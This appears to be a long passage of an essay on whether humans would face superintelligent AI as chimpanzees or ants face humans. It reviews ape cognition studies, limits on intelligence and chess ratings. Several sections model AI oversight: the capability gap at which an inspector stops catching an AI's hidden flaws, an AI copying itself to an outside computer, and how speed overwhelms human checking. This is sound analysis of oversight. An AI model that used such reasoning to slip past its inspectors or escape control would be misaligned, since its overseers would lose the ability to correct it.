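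Whether these are failures depends on the standard. In a chapter of the same volume, Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a perfectionist standard for alignment from a standard of adequacy. Most of Conitzer's stories fail the perfectionist standard, but some could meet the standard of adequacy. He concedes as much when he writes that "maybe we can settle for that", so long as people acknowledge the limitations. He also suggests that aligning a superintelligence may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well would require solving all the problems of philosophy. He borrows the term from computer science, where researchers who meet an NP-complete problem usually stop looking for a fast method that always gives an exact answer and look instead for methods that work reasonably well. One of the philosophical problems is whether there are moral facts that a superintelligence could discover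 for itself. If there are, people might feel more comfortable leaving decisions to it, but they would no longer be instructing it, and Conitzer notes that the right thing to do might turn out to be bad for humanity.

An adequate arrangement might also need less shared understanding than the memoirs suggest. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that a system's motivations need not use human concepts, as long as they together produce safe behaviour whenever the system has an opportunity to go rogue. The essay admits that this doesn't answer every worry. A system with long-term goals might still look for the nearest harmful strategy that its other motivations don't rule out, like the humans who could lead ants towards anteaters.

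In Nyholm and colleagues' summary, Roman Yampolskiy's chapter in the same volume argues that an AI that people can safely control cannot exceed human capabilities. Conitzer's bridge-builders are a conceivable exception, since they obey the ants despite being far more capable, but Conitzer simply assumes their obedience. Farquhar and colleagues also think that systems trained by their method could be strongly superhuman, despite never learning the equivalent of AlphaGo's move.

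Even a safe limit would be hard to keep during an emergency. Conitzer raises the possibility that some people would give in to incentives and let an advice-only AI act in the world, but he sets it aside as a question of feasibility. The ants in his story couldn't be tempted because they never knew a cure existed. People in an epidemic would know, since the AI would have told them, and anyone who insisted on keeping the limit would have to explain the deaths.

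## What separates humans from chimpanzees?

The comparison with chimpanzees is easier to test than the one with ants, because psychologists can give apes and people the same tasks. The results bear on whether cleverness is what gave people their power over apes.

### Two steps from zero to one

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), the philosopher Magnus Vinding accepts that humans beat chimpanzees at many mental tasks, but he traces the difference in power between the species to three traits: humans can learn language, are strongly inclined to learn from one another, and cooperate closely within their groups. He argues that these traits together produced two differences in kind. One is symbolic language, which lets people represent complex concepts and build sciences out of them. The other is cumulative technology. Many animals use sticks and stones, but on Vinding's account only humans improve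 on the tools their ancestors made.

Vinding calls each of these a zero-to-one difference, since chimpanzees have none of the thing and humans have a great deal of it. A step from none to some can happen only once, and he thinks that what remains is mostly refinement. Astronomers already predict the movements of the planets so accurately that a superintelligence could only improve the predictions slightly. Biologists already have the theory of natural selection, and he doubts that any later discovery in biology will match the leap from having no theory at all. A civilisation can harvest more energy or store more books, but he counts these as differences of quantity. He concludes that a superintelligence would not stand to humans as humans stand to chimpanzees. (He has a separate argument from chess ratings, about how wide the human range of ability is.)

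He also argues that most of the gap between chimpanzees and people today opened up after our species already existed, through thousands of years of cultural change. The first humans could presumably have learned physics if somebody had been there to teach them. David Chapman, a writer and former AI researcher, says more bluntly that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. He says that technologies that made a real difference began to pile up only a few thousand years ago, and that the industrial revolution almost certainly didn't come from a rise in innate intelligence.

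Chapman exaggerates, since people with stone tools settled Australia tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed, while chimpanzees never left Africa. But he is right that our ancestors had roughly modern brains long before they had most of their power, which counts against the view that the brains were enough.

### Apes and toddlers on the same tests

If humans are simply more intelligent than apes, they should lead by about the same margin on every kind of mental task. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this by giving 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children. The chimpanzees lived in African sanctuaries and were ten years old on average. The children were two and a half, so they had been talking for about a year but were too young to read. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such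 as keeping track of hidden food or judging which of two amounts was larger. The other six were social, and included learning from a demonstration and working out what somebody was trying to do.

| Share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Following a hidden reward to a new place | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
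| Finding a reward by the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Pointing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

The chimpanzees matched the children on the physical tasks and scored about half as well on the social ones. The gap was widest when they had to learn how to solve a problem by watching someone else. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with other people, and that children use these to acquire most of their other skills. They expect that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities.

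The evidence is good, but the contrast between the physical and social totals makes it look slightly stronger than it is. A participant could succeed by guessing on 90% of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones, and guessing tends to hide differences in ability. The children also did better than the apes on three of the four tasks about causes. Herrmann and colleagues therefore accept that the human speciality may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That ability would be closer to ordinary intelligence than a talent for learning from others is.

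Two later comparisons make the scores harder to relate to brain size. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons, which did about as well as the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) reports a similar result for ravens. Either larger brains help less than we would expect, or these tasks are too easy to show how much they help.

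Adult humans are far better than chimpanzees at physical problems too, but the results from two-year-olds don't show how much of the later improvement comes from culture and how much from a maturing brain. Raising a control group of children without culture to find out would be unethical.

### The chimpanzee with the remarkable memory

Both sides of the debate about AI have repeated the claim that chimpanzees have better short-term memory than people. Russell used it in his reply to Kelly, and Vinding uses it to question whether humans are simply smarter. The evidence for the claim comes largely from one chimpanzee, Ayumu. Inoue and Matsuzawa, in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), taught six chimpanzees the order of the numerals from 1 to 9 on a touch screen. In their hardest test, five numerals appeared in scattered positions for as little as 210 milliseconds, too briefly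 for the eyes to explore the screen, before white squares covered them. The participant then had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they covered.

Ayumu got about 79% of these trials right at the shortest exposure, and shortening the exposure barely affected him. The nine university students got steadily worse as the time shrank, and none came close to his score. But Ayumu had practised for many sessions, whereas each student did a single test session. When Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, let two people practise, both matched him. Cook and Wilson (2010) trained two students for 15,000 trials each. By the end of training, with the numerals on screen for 650 milliseconds, one scored 100% and the other 98%. According to the blogger Jason Collins in *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, both students ended up better than Ayumu.

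Psychologists still disagree about how much chimpanzees can hold in working memory. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (2022), a review by Read and colleagues, estimates their capacity at two items, give or take one, compared with about seven for humans. This seems inconsistent with Ayumu's performance with five numerals, although Collins notes that the reviewers doubt whether Ayumu's task measures working memory. The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own* describes an experiment in which chimpanzees had to remember which boxes they had already searched. The best performers remembered at least four, and one young chimpanzee remembered more than seven.

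This barely affects Russell's argument, because he mentioned the chimpanzees' memory only as a concession. It removes one of Vinding's reasons for doubting that humans are smarter in every way, but he can still cite the results on social learning.

### Why the claims about ape language shrank

Vinding's first step would be in doubt if apes could learn language from a good teacher, as many scientists in the 1970s believed they could. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) describe this research in *Lessons from a Chimp*. In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner took in Washoe, an infant chimpanzee from the American space programme, and raised her in a trailer with clothes and plastic toys. She learned 132 signs of American Sign Language within a few years, and once signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Another chimpanzee, Sarah, used plastic tokens and seemed to grasp some differences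 in word order. Francine Patterson reported that her gorilla, Koko, knew more than 1,000 signs, and in 1978 she declared that language was no longer exclusively human.

The psychologist Herbert Terrace tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky, after the linguist Noam Chomsky. He hoped that Nim might one day interpret for wild chimpanzees. Unlike his predecessors, Terrace recorded the sessions on video and counted the signs. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim to make the sign that suited the situation. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange, in no grammatical order. Terrace proposed that the apes had simply learned to keep signing until the food or the tickling arrived. Earlier researchers had collected impressive anecdotes but had run no controls that could rule this out. After Terrace published his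 results, funding for the research disappeared.

Apes can learn many signs and use them to get things, but the evidence that they form sentences has not held up. Vinding's figure of zero therefore looks roughly right for grammatical language, though not for the use of symbols. Washoe had human company, human toys and daily lessons and still didn't acquire human language, which suggests that culture alone isn't enough.

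Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, tell this history as a warning to people who study whether AI systems pursue hidden aims. They also point out that the first non-human agent to master natural language was an AI system. A superintelligence would therefore already have language, Vinding's first step. People may be able to question it, but they would not have the advantage over it that language gives them over chimpanzees.

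### Chimpanzees that change their minds

More careful experiments have sometimes raised scientists' opinion of chimpanzees. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (*Science*, 2025), researchers at a Ugandan sanctuary hid food in one of two containers and gave each chimpanzee a clue. The chimpanzee chose a container, received a second clue that favoured the other one, and could then choose again. A weak clue might be the rattle of food in a shaken box, and a strong one a direct view of the food (404 Media, *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*). The chimpanzees mostly kept to their first choice when the second clue was weaker and switched when it was stronger, as a formal model of rational belief revision predicted.

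*Chimps can do something that AI can't* (Flam, 2025) describes a test in which researchers revealed to chimpanzees that the fruit they had seen was only a picture. The animals then discounted the picture and used weaker clues they remembered to find the food. Between 15 and 23 chimpanzees took part in each of the study's five experiments.

The researchers infer that chimpanzees weigh evidence and reflect on its quality. This inference is subject to a warning that the psychologist Daniel Povinelli and two colleagues gave in 2000, that apes and humans can behave alike in social life without having the same thoughts (quoted in Language Log's *Povinelli et al. on "Reinterpretation"*). But the experimenters had at least stated in advance what a rational animal would do, which the teachers of Washoe and Koko never did.

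If the inference is right, it supports Vinding's argument. An individual chimpanzee can reason about evidence, yet chimpanzees have no science. Science requires people to record their conclusions and others to build on them.

### Do other animals build on what they inherit?

In cumulative culture, each generation improves on the knowledge and technology it inherits. Dean, Kendal and colleagues looked for a small version of this in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012), using a three-stage puzzle box. Sliding a door released a poor reward. Pressing a button then let the door slide further to a better one, and turning a dial gave access to the best. The rewards were carrot, apple and grapes for chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys, and increasingly attractive stickers for children aged three and four.

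After 30 hours with the box, one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage and four others the second. Chimpanzees did little better in further groups where the researchers had trained one female to solve the whole box. No capuchin reached the third stage in 53 hours, but 15 of the 35 children reached it within two and a half hours.

The children worked on the box together. The researchers counted 23 occasions on which one child taught another, always in words, and 215 on which a child gave away a sticker. They saw no chimpanzee or capuchin hand over food voluntarily. Every child who reached the third stage had been taught, received gifts or copied others, and most had benefited from at least two of these.

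This does not quite prove that the children needed one another. *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* (2020), a follow-up that Dean co-wrote, reports that children given the box without any social support could also reach the final stage. In National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*, the primatologist Victoria Horner wondered whether the children would have been as generous if the rewards had been sweets. She also thought that chimpanzees might need longer to invent something and pass it on.

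Chimpanzees may also be reluctant to give up a method that works. *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes* (2016) describes chimpanzees that had learned a laborious way to get a token from a box and then watched a companion use a quicker one, but only a small minority switched. When the experimenters made the old method much less efficient, most of the animals that had watched the companion switched strategies, and the majority of those later combined parts of what they had learned. Dean and colleagues had found no sign of such conservatism with their box, so the importance of conservatism remains uncertain.

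The strongest recent evidence in chimpanzees' favor concerns copying. Some researchers believe that apes never copy know-how, and that each ape reinvents its group's techniques with a little prompting from the others. *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 66 chimpanzees in Zambia. They were given a machine that released peanuts if they fetched a wooden ball, pulled out a drawer, held it open, put the ball in and pushed the drawer shut. None succeeded in three months, although two groups broke the lid off and ate the peanuts. The researchers then trained one female in each group. Over the next 39 sessions, 14 other chimpanzees learned the skill, each after watching a successful performance at least nine times. The task was still difficult to learn, and one chimpanzee, Renate, watched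 406 times without ever solving it.

Accumulation requires improving a skill as well as copying it. In this case the chimpanzees hadn't invented the skill either, because humans supplied the first solution. Copying such a skill may not require a large brain, since *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024) claims that insects can do it too.

A few animal traditions do seem to improve. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* (2025) gives the example of bighorn sheep that conservationists moved to new ranges. At first the sheep didn't migrate, but over several generations they travelled further and became better at reaching fresh grass. *The evolution of the concepts of 'primate culture' in Western science* (2026) reports that researchers who reviewed 50 years of potato-washing by Japanese macaques found cumulative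 culture "at least in a simple form". The primatologist Christophe Boesch argues that chimpanzees' techniques for cracking nuts and extracting honey also developed in stages. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* gives his case serious consideration but notes that he inferred this history, since nobody observed it.

Chimpanzees were already cracking nuts with stones more than 4,000 years ago. Since then, people have gone from bronze tools to microchips. The difference is so large that Vinding's "zero" is a fair approximation for many purposes, though not exact. *Atypical tool and object use in wild immature chimpanzees reveals developmental pathways* (2025) describes the view that humans and their relatives differ mainly in how they copy and in how often and how fast they innovate and spread what they learn.

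### A small change in the brain could still have mattered enormously

Defenders of the chimpanzee comparison can accept nearly all of this evidence and reply that culture needs a brain capable of supporting it. Human brains are roughly three times as large as those of other great apes, and teaching Washoe could not make up for that difference. Vinding himself describes the human brain as "by far the most cultural brain of all". On this view, as in Bostrom's account of the gorillas, a fairly modest biological change was enough to start the accumulation of culture.

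A toy model shows how a modest change could have so large an effect. Suppose that each generation keeps a share r of what the last one knew and adds one new discovery. Its stock of knowledge then settles at

K = 1 / (1 − r)

discoveries. A species that keeps half of what it inherits never has more than two. One that keeps 90% reaches ten, and one that keeps 99% reaches a hundred. In this model the members of all three species are equally inventive, and only their ability to hand things on differs. Real people do better still, because old discoveries help them make new ones.

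The model supports Vinding against anyone who credits human power to individual genius. But it also supports his critics, since a feature of the brain may make r higher. European Scientist's *Learning sequential information separates humans from other primates* reports the hypothesis that humans evolved an unusual ability to remember sequences, which both language and planning require. Read and colleagues find that working memory grew during human evolution in parallel with the complexity of stone tools. This doesn't show which caused which, and *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* raises the possibility that behaviour accumulates simply because individuals pass it on, without any special mental ability.

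The long delay Chapman points to also fits the reply. If people needed hundreds of thousands of years to build up useful knowledge, they could have had the decisive ability for most of that time while achieving little. An AI would not have to wait as long, because it could start with what humans have already written down. Vinding would answer that human progress came from large networks of people and their tools, so a better brain in one machine shouldn't suddenly surpass the rest of the world. That is a reasonable argument against expecting a single AI to take off, but it is weaker if large numbers of AI systems share what they learn.

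### Could there be another step?

The reply's boldest claim is that an AI might take a comparable step of a kind that people cannot name. Vinding says that the earlier steps "cannot be repeated". In one sense this is true by definition, because nobody can invent language for the first time twice. But this doesn't help him much, because the chimpanzee comparison only requires some other step, and whether one exists is a separate question.

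Vinding's own examples suggest that there have already been more than two steps. He includes the move from no external memory to books and hard disks in his second step, but people were talking and making tools long before anyone wrote anything down. Somebody who lived before writing could have argued, as he does, that humans had already made the great leaps and had only refinements ahead of them. Whether writing was a new step or an improvement on speech depends on how we describe it. Similarly, if a machine could pass a learned skill directly to another machine, without teaching, a critic could call this a third step and Vinding could call it faster communication.

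The evidence that animals have a little culture further weakens Vinding's argument. If chimpanzees, macaques and sheep accumulate small amounts, then humans came to dominate them through an enormous difference in degree, and differences in degree can happen again. In the toy model, raising r from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the stock of knowledge by ten once more. Vinding could answer that there may not be ten times as much worth knowing. His example of the planets is good evidence of this for one branch of astronomy, and he says only that the steps cannot be repeated "in many respects" and that later improvements will "likely" matter less. But he doesn't examine how many other sciences resemble the prediction of orbits. He gives reasons to expect smaller gains in some familiar fields, but he assumes that no unfamiliar step remains.

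His opponents have no better evidence. Nobody can test for a step that nobody can name, and our ancestors' inability to foresee physics doesn't show that something equally surprising awaits us. A reader who was undecided after the arguments over mice and leopards has little reason to become confident now.

The research on apes counts against the simple inference that a better individual brain leads to dominance, because a brain that could learn physics was of limited use to people who had nobody to teach them. Someone who argues from chimpanzees to AI therefore needs to claim that AI systems would be much better than people at building on one another's work, not only that each system would score higher on tests. This claim is easier to investigate than the original one, and it may turn out to be true.

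## Do the comparisons assume unbounded intelligence?

Vinding doubts that much is left to discover. Kelly (2017) doubts that minds can become much cleverer than ours. Kelly is the founding editor of *Wired*, and Russell used the chimpanzee comparison in reply to him. He lists five assumptions behind the fear of an AI takeover and says that there is no evidence for any of them. One is that "intelligence can be expanded without limit". He writes that temperature, space, time and speed are all finite, as far as scientists know, so reason is presumably finite too. He says people imagine that its limit is far above us, as we are far above ants, and asks why the limit couldn't be us or something only slightly above us.

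Intelligence probably has a limit, but that alone shouldn't reassure anyone. Speed, Kelly's own example, also has a limit, yet light travels more than 20 million times as fast as the best sprinter. A limit close to the human level would be reassuring, but Kelly supports that possibility mostly with a question.

The people he criticises don't need an infinite scale either, since Good's and Bostrom's definitions require only a mind far better than any human's. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, says that nothing matters more than the possibility that AI research will succeed. Yet he is confident that no machine will break the laws of physics or compute anything that a Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised model of a computer, can't. Within those limits, a machine can only reach its answers more efficiently, as a quantum computer could when factoring large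 numbers.

Turing's limit puts people level with every possible machine, because a clerk with a pen, endless paper and endless time could carry out any computation that a machine could. Kelly himself explains why this equality matters so little when he argues against the idea of copying human minds in silicon. He writes that all computers are equivalent only if they have infinite memory and time, and that in the real world a difference in time can be a matter of life and death. The clerk could not oversee a machine if checking a morning of its work took ten thousand years.

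### How much room does the argument need?

Let H be the level of the human overseers at some task, C the ceiling for that task, and G the gap at which a particular kind of oversight fails. However good an AI becomes, it can't be more than C − H ahead of its overseers. It can therefore defeat that kind of oversight by being better at the task only if

C − H ≥ G

A ceiling exactly G above the human level would satisfy this condition, and so would an infinite one. Even then, oversight fails only if developers build a system that far ahead of humans.

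G depends on how well the overseers have to do. Take the inspection game again, in which an AI tries to slip flaws past an inspector, and suppose that Elo ratings describe it. If the inspector has to catch at least a share p of the flaws, rearranging the Elo formula gives

G = 400 × log10((1 − p) / p)

An inspector who has to catch one flaw in ten can cope with an AI up to 382 points ahead. If one in a hundred is enough, the inspector can cope with a gap of up to 798 points. If the ceiling for this game is 600 points above the best inspectors, a good enough AI could push the catch rate below one in ten, but even a perfect AI would lose about 3% of the rounds.

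Catching so few flaws would sometimes be enough. If an AI had to falsify a thousand invoices, and its operators would switch it off at the first discovery, an inspector who caught one in a hundred would almost certainly stop it. But the same inspector would almost certainly fail if the AI had to succeed only once, for example by copying itself to an outside computer. A finite ceiling can therefore protect people against some dangers but not others.

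### Perfect chess and perfect noughts and crosses

Chess shows that a bounded gap can still be large enough for the weaker side to lose almost every game. Vinding gives Magnus Carlsen's 2882 as the highest human rating, and cites estimates that the best possible machine would be rated around 3600. C − H is then about 718 points, which is not very large on a scale where beginners start at about 300. But at that distance the human can expect only 1.6% of the points, or roughly three draws and 97 losses in a hundred games.

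Carlsen's rating has since fallen slightly, to 2804 on the December 2026 ranking list, according to Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна* (2026), though he is still the only player above 2800. The estimate for perfect play now looks too low. CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess programs against one another, rated the program Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 on its blitz list of 16 May, almost 200 points above the supposed maximum.

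Stockfish hasn't become better than perfect. CCRL calculates its ratings from games between programs, while Carlsen's rating comes from games between people, so the same number doesn't necessarily mean the same strength. Ratings also differ between program lists. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 in Fischer Random chess but 3829 in Chess324, both variants that shuffle the pieces on the back row. He advises readers to look at other groups' lists as well.

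Draws also complicate the ratings. They made up almost 46% of the nearly two million games behind the blitz list, and a program's rating reflects little of its extra strength if it keeps drawing with weaker programs. Schröder left the draws out of another list in *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, and Stockfish 13 was rated 4098, with 1,157 wins and 46 losses. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with best play on both sides. If so, even a perfect player can't beat an opponent who never makes a losing mistake, and its rating depends partly on who its opponents are. The figure of 3600 is therefore best treated as a guess about how a perfect player would do against people.

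The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact figure. The table includes a strong amateur, whom chess players would call an expert, and one row that uses Stockfish's rating of 3792 as if it were on the human scale.

| Human player | Assumed ceiling | Gap | Human's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsen at his peak (2882) | 3600 | 718 | 1.6% |
| Carlsen in December 2026 (2804) | 3600 | 796 | 1.0% |
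| Carlsen at his peak (2882) | 3792 | 910 | 0.5% |
| A strong amateur (2100) | 3600 | 1,500 | 0.02% |

A perfect chess player would be about as far above Carlsen at his peak as Carlsen was above a strong amateur. The amateur has almost no chance of beating Carlsen, but can read a book of his games, follow the notes and see afterwards why a move worked, which no chimpanzee can do. If every task were like chess, people would still lose to a superintelligence, but comparing them to chimpanzees or ants would not describe their position very well.

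In other games, C − H is zero. A ten-year-old can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and two perfect players always draw, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw with the child. It would also do no better than the child at guessing the toss of a fair coin. C − H is close to zero in Vinding's example of the planets, because astronomers' predictions are already so accurate. For other tasks, such as finding security flaws in a large computer program or talking somebody into a bad decision, nobody knows where the ceiling is.

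Ceilings on performance therefore differ from task to task, and the ones that matter most are on tasks that would help a system gain power or hide what it was doing. Being far better than people at a few of these could be enough to undermine human oversight, even if people could still match the system at simpler tasks such as noughts and crosses.

Kelly doubts that any one system could surpass people at everything, because engineers can't optimise every dimension at once and a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. He notes that two centuries after the industrial revolution, no single machine beats the average person at every physical task. But this trade-off only means that a generalist will lose to specialist machines. It could still beat people, who are also generalists. An ordinary laptop, for example, plays worse chess than a computer built for chess but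 still beats every grandmaster.

### Is the human range wide?

Vinding uses the chess figures to make a bolder argument against Yudkowsky's scale. A numerical version he quotes puts rats at 30, chimps at 60, the village idiot at 90 and Einstein at 100, while a future AI might be hundreds of points higher. In chess, by contrast, almost 2,600 points separate a beginner from Carlsen at his peak, and only about 700 separate Carlsen from perfect play. Computers also needed more than four decades, and a million times more computing power, to go from beating a novice to beating the world champion in 1997. If other abilities are similar, most of the possible improvement is within the human range, with little room above it. Vinding acknowledges that chess is a limited game and can't settle the matter.

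Much of the spread in human chess ratings comes from practice. Somebody rated 300 has barely learned the rules and might be a thousand points better a few years later, with the same brain. Yudkowsky was comparing brains, so the chess figures don't refute him directly. But they are the right figures for questions about oversight, because what an inspector can catch depends on the skill they have already developed.

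But a wide human range is a disadvantage for that purpose, because the wider it is, the further a typical overseer is from the ceiling. People as exceptional as Carlsen is at chess won't be available to inspect everything, so companies and governments will mostly have to rely on people of more ordinary skill. The strong amateur in the table can expect about one point in 5,600 games against a perfect player, although the formula is only a rough guide for gaps this large.

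Recent systems have also moved through the human range much faster than chess programs did. The hardest tier of FrontierMath consists of research-level mathematics problems collected by the institute Epoch AI. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best system solved about 5% of them when the tier appeared in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected set fourteen months later. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the best system scored 0.5% when the test came out in March. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions, and 99.9% with features OpenAI had designed to help it manage the text it is working with.

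These results support Yudkowsky's forecast that an AI could cross the human range soon after looking stupid. They give much less support to his picture of what lies above that range. An AI may cross the range quickly because the range is narrow or because AI is improving fast, and developers have been spending heavily to speed up that improvement. Scores on both tests also stop at 100%. People can already solve everything on ARC-AGI-3, so a system with a perfect score has caught up with them on these puzzles, but its score can't show how well it would do on something harder.

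### Speed under a low ceiling

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three ways a system could greatly exceed people. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom thinks any of these could eventually create the others. But if the quality of thought has a ceiling close to the human level, only the first two would be possible.

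Aguirre's example of a slow chief executive in *Control Inversion* shows how much speed could do by itself if we remove the company's other advantages. In his version, the company is also expanding rapidly, produces more information than the executive can absorb, and has goals that diverge from the executive's. Aguirre maintains that differences in speed, complexity and depth of thought would make control impossible or meaningless even if a system were perfectly aligned.

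Suppose that the company has a single employee, who is entirely loyal and exactly as able as the executive but works fifty times as fast. On any question that both have time to think through, C − H is zero. In each hour of the executive's day, the employee does 50 hours of work. If it takes a tenth as long to check work as to do it, the executive needs five hours to check what arrives in one, and four fifths of it goes through unread. More generally, if n employees work s times as fast as the executive, and checking takes a fraction c of the time that the work would have taken the executive, the largest share that the executive can check is

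1 / (n × s × c)

or everything, if the result is more than one. With a hundred such employees, the executive can check 0.2% of the work. None of them is any cleverer than the boss.

If the executive answered one question an hour, the employee would wait 50 hours for each answer, which is longer than a working week. The delay is similar in another of Aguirre's illustrations, which asks readers to imagine being a newborn AGI, loyal to a creator who is a potted fern. The fern may have left detailed notes, and the AGI can ask it one question a week. The AGI will have to make many judgements alone, so Aguirre asks whether the fern is really in control. The fern is also much stupider than the AGI, but the employee faces a similar wait even though the executive and the employee are equally clever.

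Speed is probably the easiest advantage to take away, because people can make a system wait. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that compulsory approvals hold back superintelligent agents more than others, because agents that waste so little time searching have less slack to absorb a delay. Suppose a project takes a person 1,000 hours of thought and 100 hours of waiting for permission. A system that thinks fifty times as fast needs 20 hours of thought and the same 100 hours of waiting. It finishes in 120 hours instead of 1,100, so it is only about nine times as fast overall. The steps that nobody can speed up limit the gain from speeding up the rest, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

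If checking takes a tenth of the effort of the original thinking, 100 hours is also just long enough for a person to check 1,000 hours' worth of thought. The executive could therefore keep up with the loyal employee by insisting on the wait. The company would lose most of the benefit of having such a fast employee, and Aguirre expects competition and the economic pressure to delegate to weaken such precautions.

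Experiments take time, even under competitive pressure. Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Experiments on cells take days, months or years to show results, and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations help, but they run faster than reality only because they leave something out. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* similarly predicts a "slow explosion", in which a superintelligence becomes more competent over months or years because it has to wait for experiments.

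This is a good argument against overnight breakthroughs in medicine, but it is weaker for mathematics and programming, where a system can test most of its ideas on a computer. Even a delay of a few months would give a government little time to respond. A limit on how fast a system learns also doesn't necessarily limit how much it can eventually know.

*The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* examines the value of speed by considering a room from an anime in which more time passes than outside. The essay finds surprisingly few uses for the room, partly because of Amdahl's law and partly because it has serious drawbacks for the people inside, who would age a year for each year they spent there. But the essay argues that most of the disadvantages would not apply to an AI, or that its developers could reduce them, so an AI could make good use of extra speed.

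### Is the ceiling near or far?

Ceilings vary so much between tasks that there may be no single number for the ceiling of intelligence in general. People still disagree about whether most of the important ceilings are near the human level.

The best argument that limits to intelligence are near, at least in practice, is that each further gain takes far more resources. Kelly asked the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially. Kurzweil replied that each further level of ability requires exponentially more computation and complexity, so exponential effort adds levels at a steady rate. Chess roughly fits this pattern. A million-fold increase in computing power, or about twenty doublings, helped to raise programs from a novice's rating of 800 to a champion's rating of about 2,800. Each doubling therefore added at most about 100 points on average, and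 less if better software accounts for some of the gain. Developers could run out of money or electricity well before they reached any theoretical maximum. But even steady gains like these soon leave an opponent with almost no chance of winning.

The main argument that the ceilings are far away is that human brains evolved under constraints that engineers don't share. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and an adult brain runs on about 20 watts. Bostrom notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, whereas a processor goes through billions of cycles. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues on these grounds that Kelly and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who had expanded on Kelly's objections, confuse the trade-offs of evolved brains with limits on intelligence in general. Aguirre thinks that artificial systems could be hundreds of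 times as fast as people, hold more in mind at once and work together in larger groups.

It would also be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had reached the maximum possible intelligence with the first species able to ask about it. For roughly this reason, Conitzer doubts that there is "not much further to go". Another reply to Kelly, Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, says machine intelligence will almost certainly surpass ours eventually.

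These are strong reasons to doubt that humans are at the maximum, but weaker reasons to think the maximum is as far above us as we are above ants. Faster signals and a larger memory would certainly make a system faster and let it handle more at once, but nobody knows how much they would improve its best ideas.

If the ceiling on quality is close to the human level, neither animal comparison fits. People would be in the position of Aguirre's chief executive, with more and faster colleagues than they could supervise, but they could understand any colleague's work given time. If the ceiling is moderately higher, people would be like the strong amateur playing Carlsen. If the amateur's life depended on the game, Bostrom's point about the gorillas would apply to him, but he would understand afterwards how he had lost.

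The chimpanzee is a good comparison only if there are important things that people can't learn to do at all, as Washoe couldn't learn grammar. A superintelligence's very high rating at tasks people already perform wouldn't establish this, because a chimpanzee can't learn to play chess even badly. The comparison with ants would hold only if most of what a superintelligence did were beyond people in this way, so that they might not even recognise it as the work of a mind.

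## Could anything lie beyond human understanding?

Martin Rees, a cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society, suspects that there are things people can't learn. In a remark about alien life reported by Brahmand News, he said that parts of reality might be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. In *We'll Never Hit Barriers To Scientific Understanding* (2014), he argues against the belief in the title. Human brains evolved to cope with a human-scale environment, so he finds it remarkable that we can make sense of atoms and galaxies. He sees no reason to expect this success to extend to everything, though he thinks most sciences are still far from a limit. In the New Statesman (2010), he guessed that efforts to understand very complex systems, above all our own brains, would reach a limit first, and that computers might then make discoveries by "brute force".

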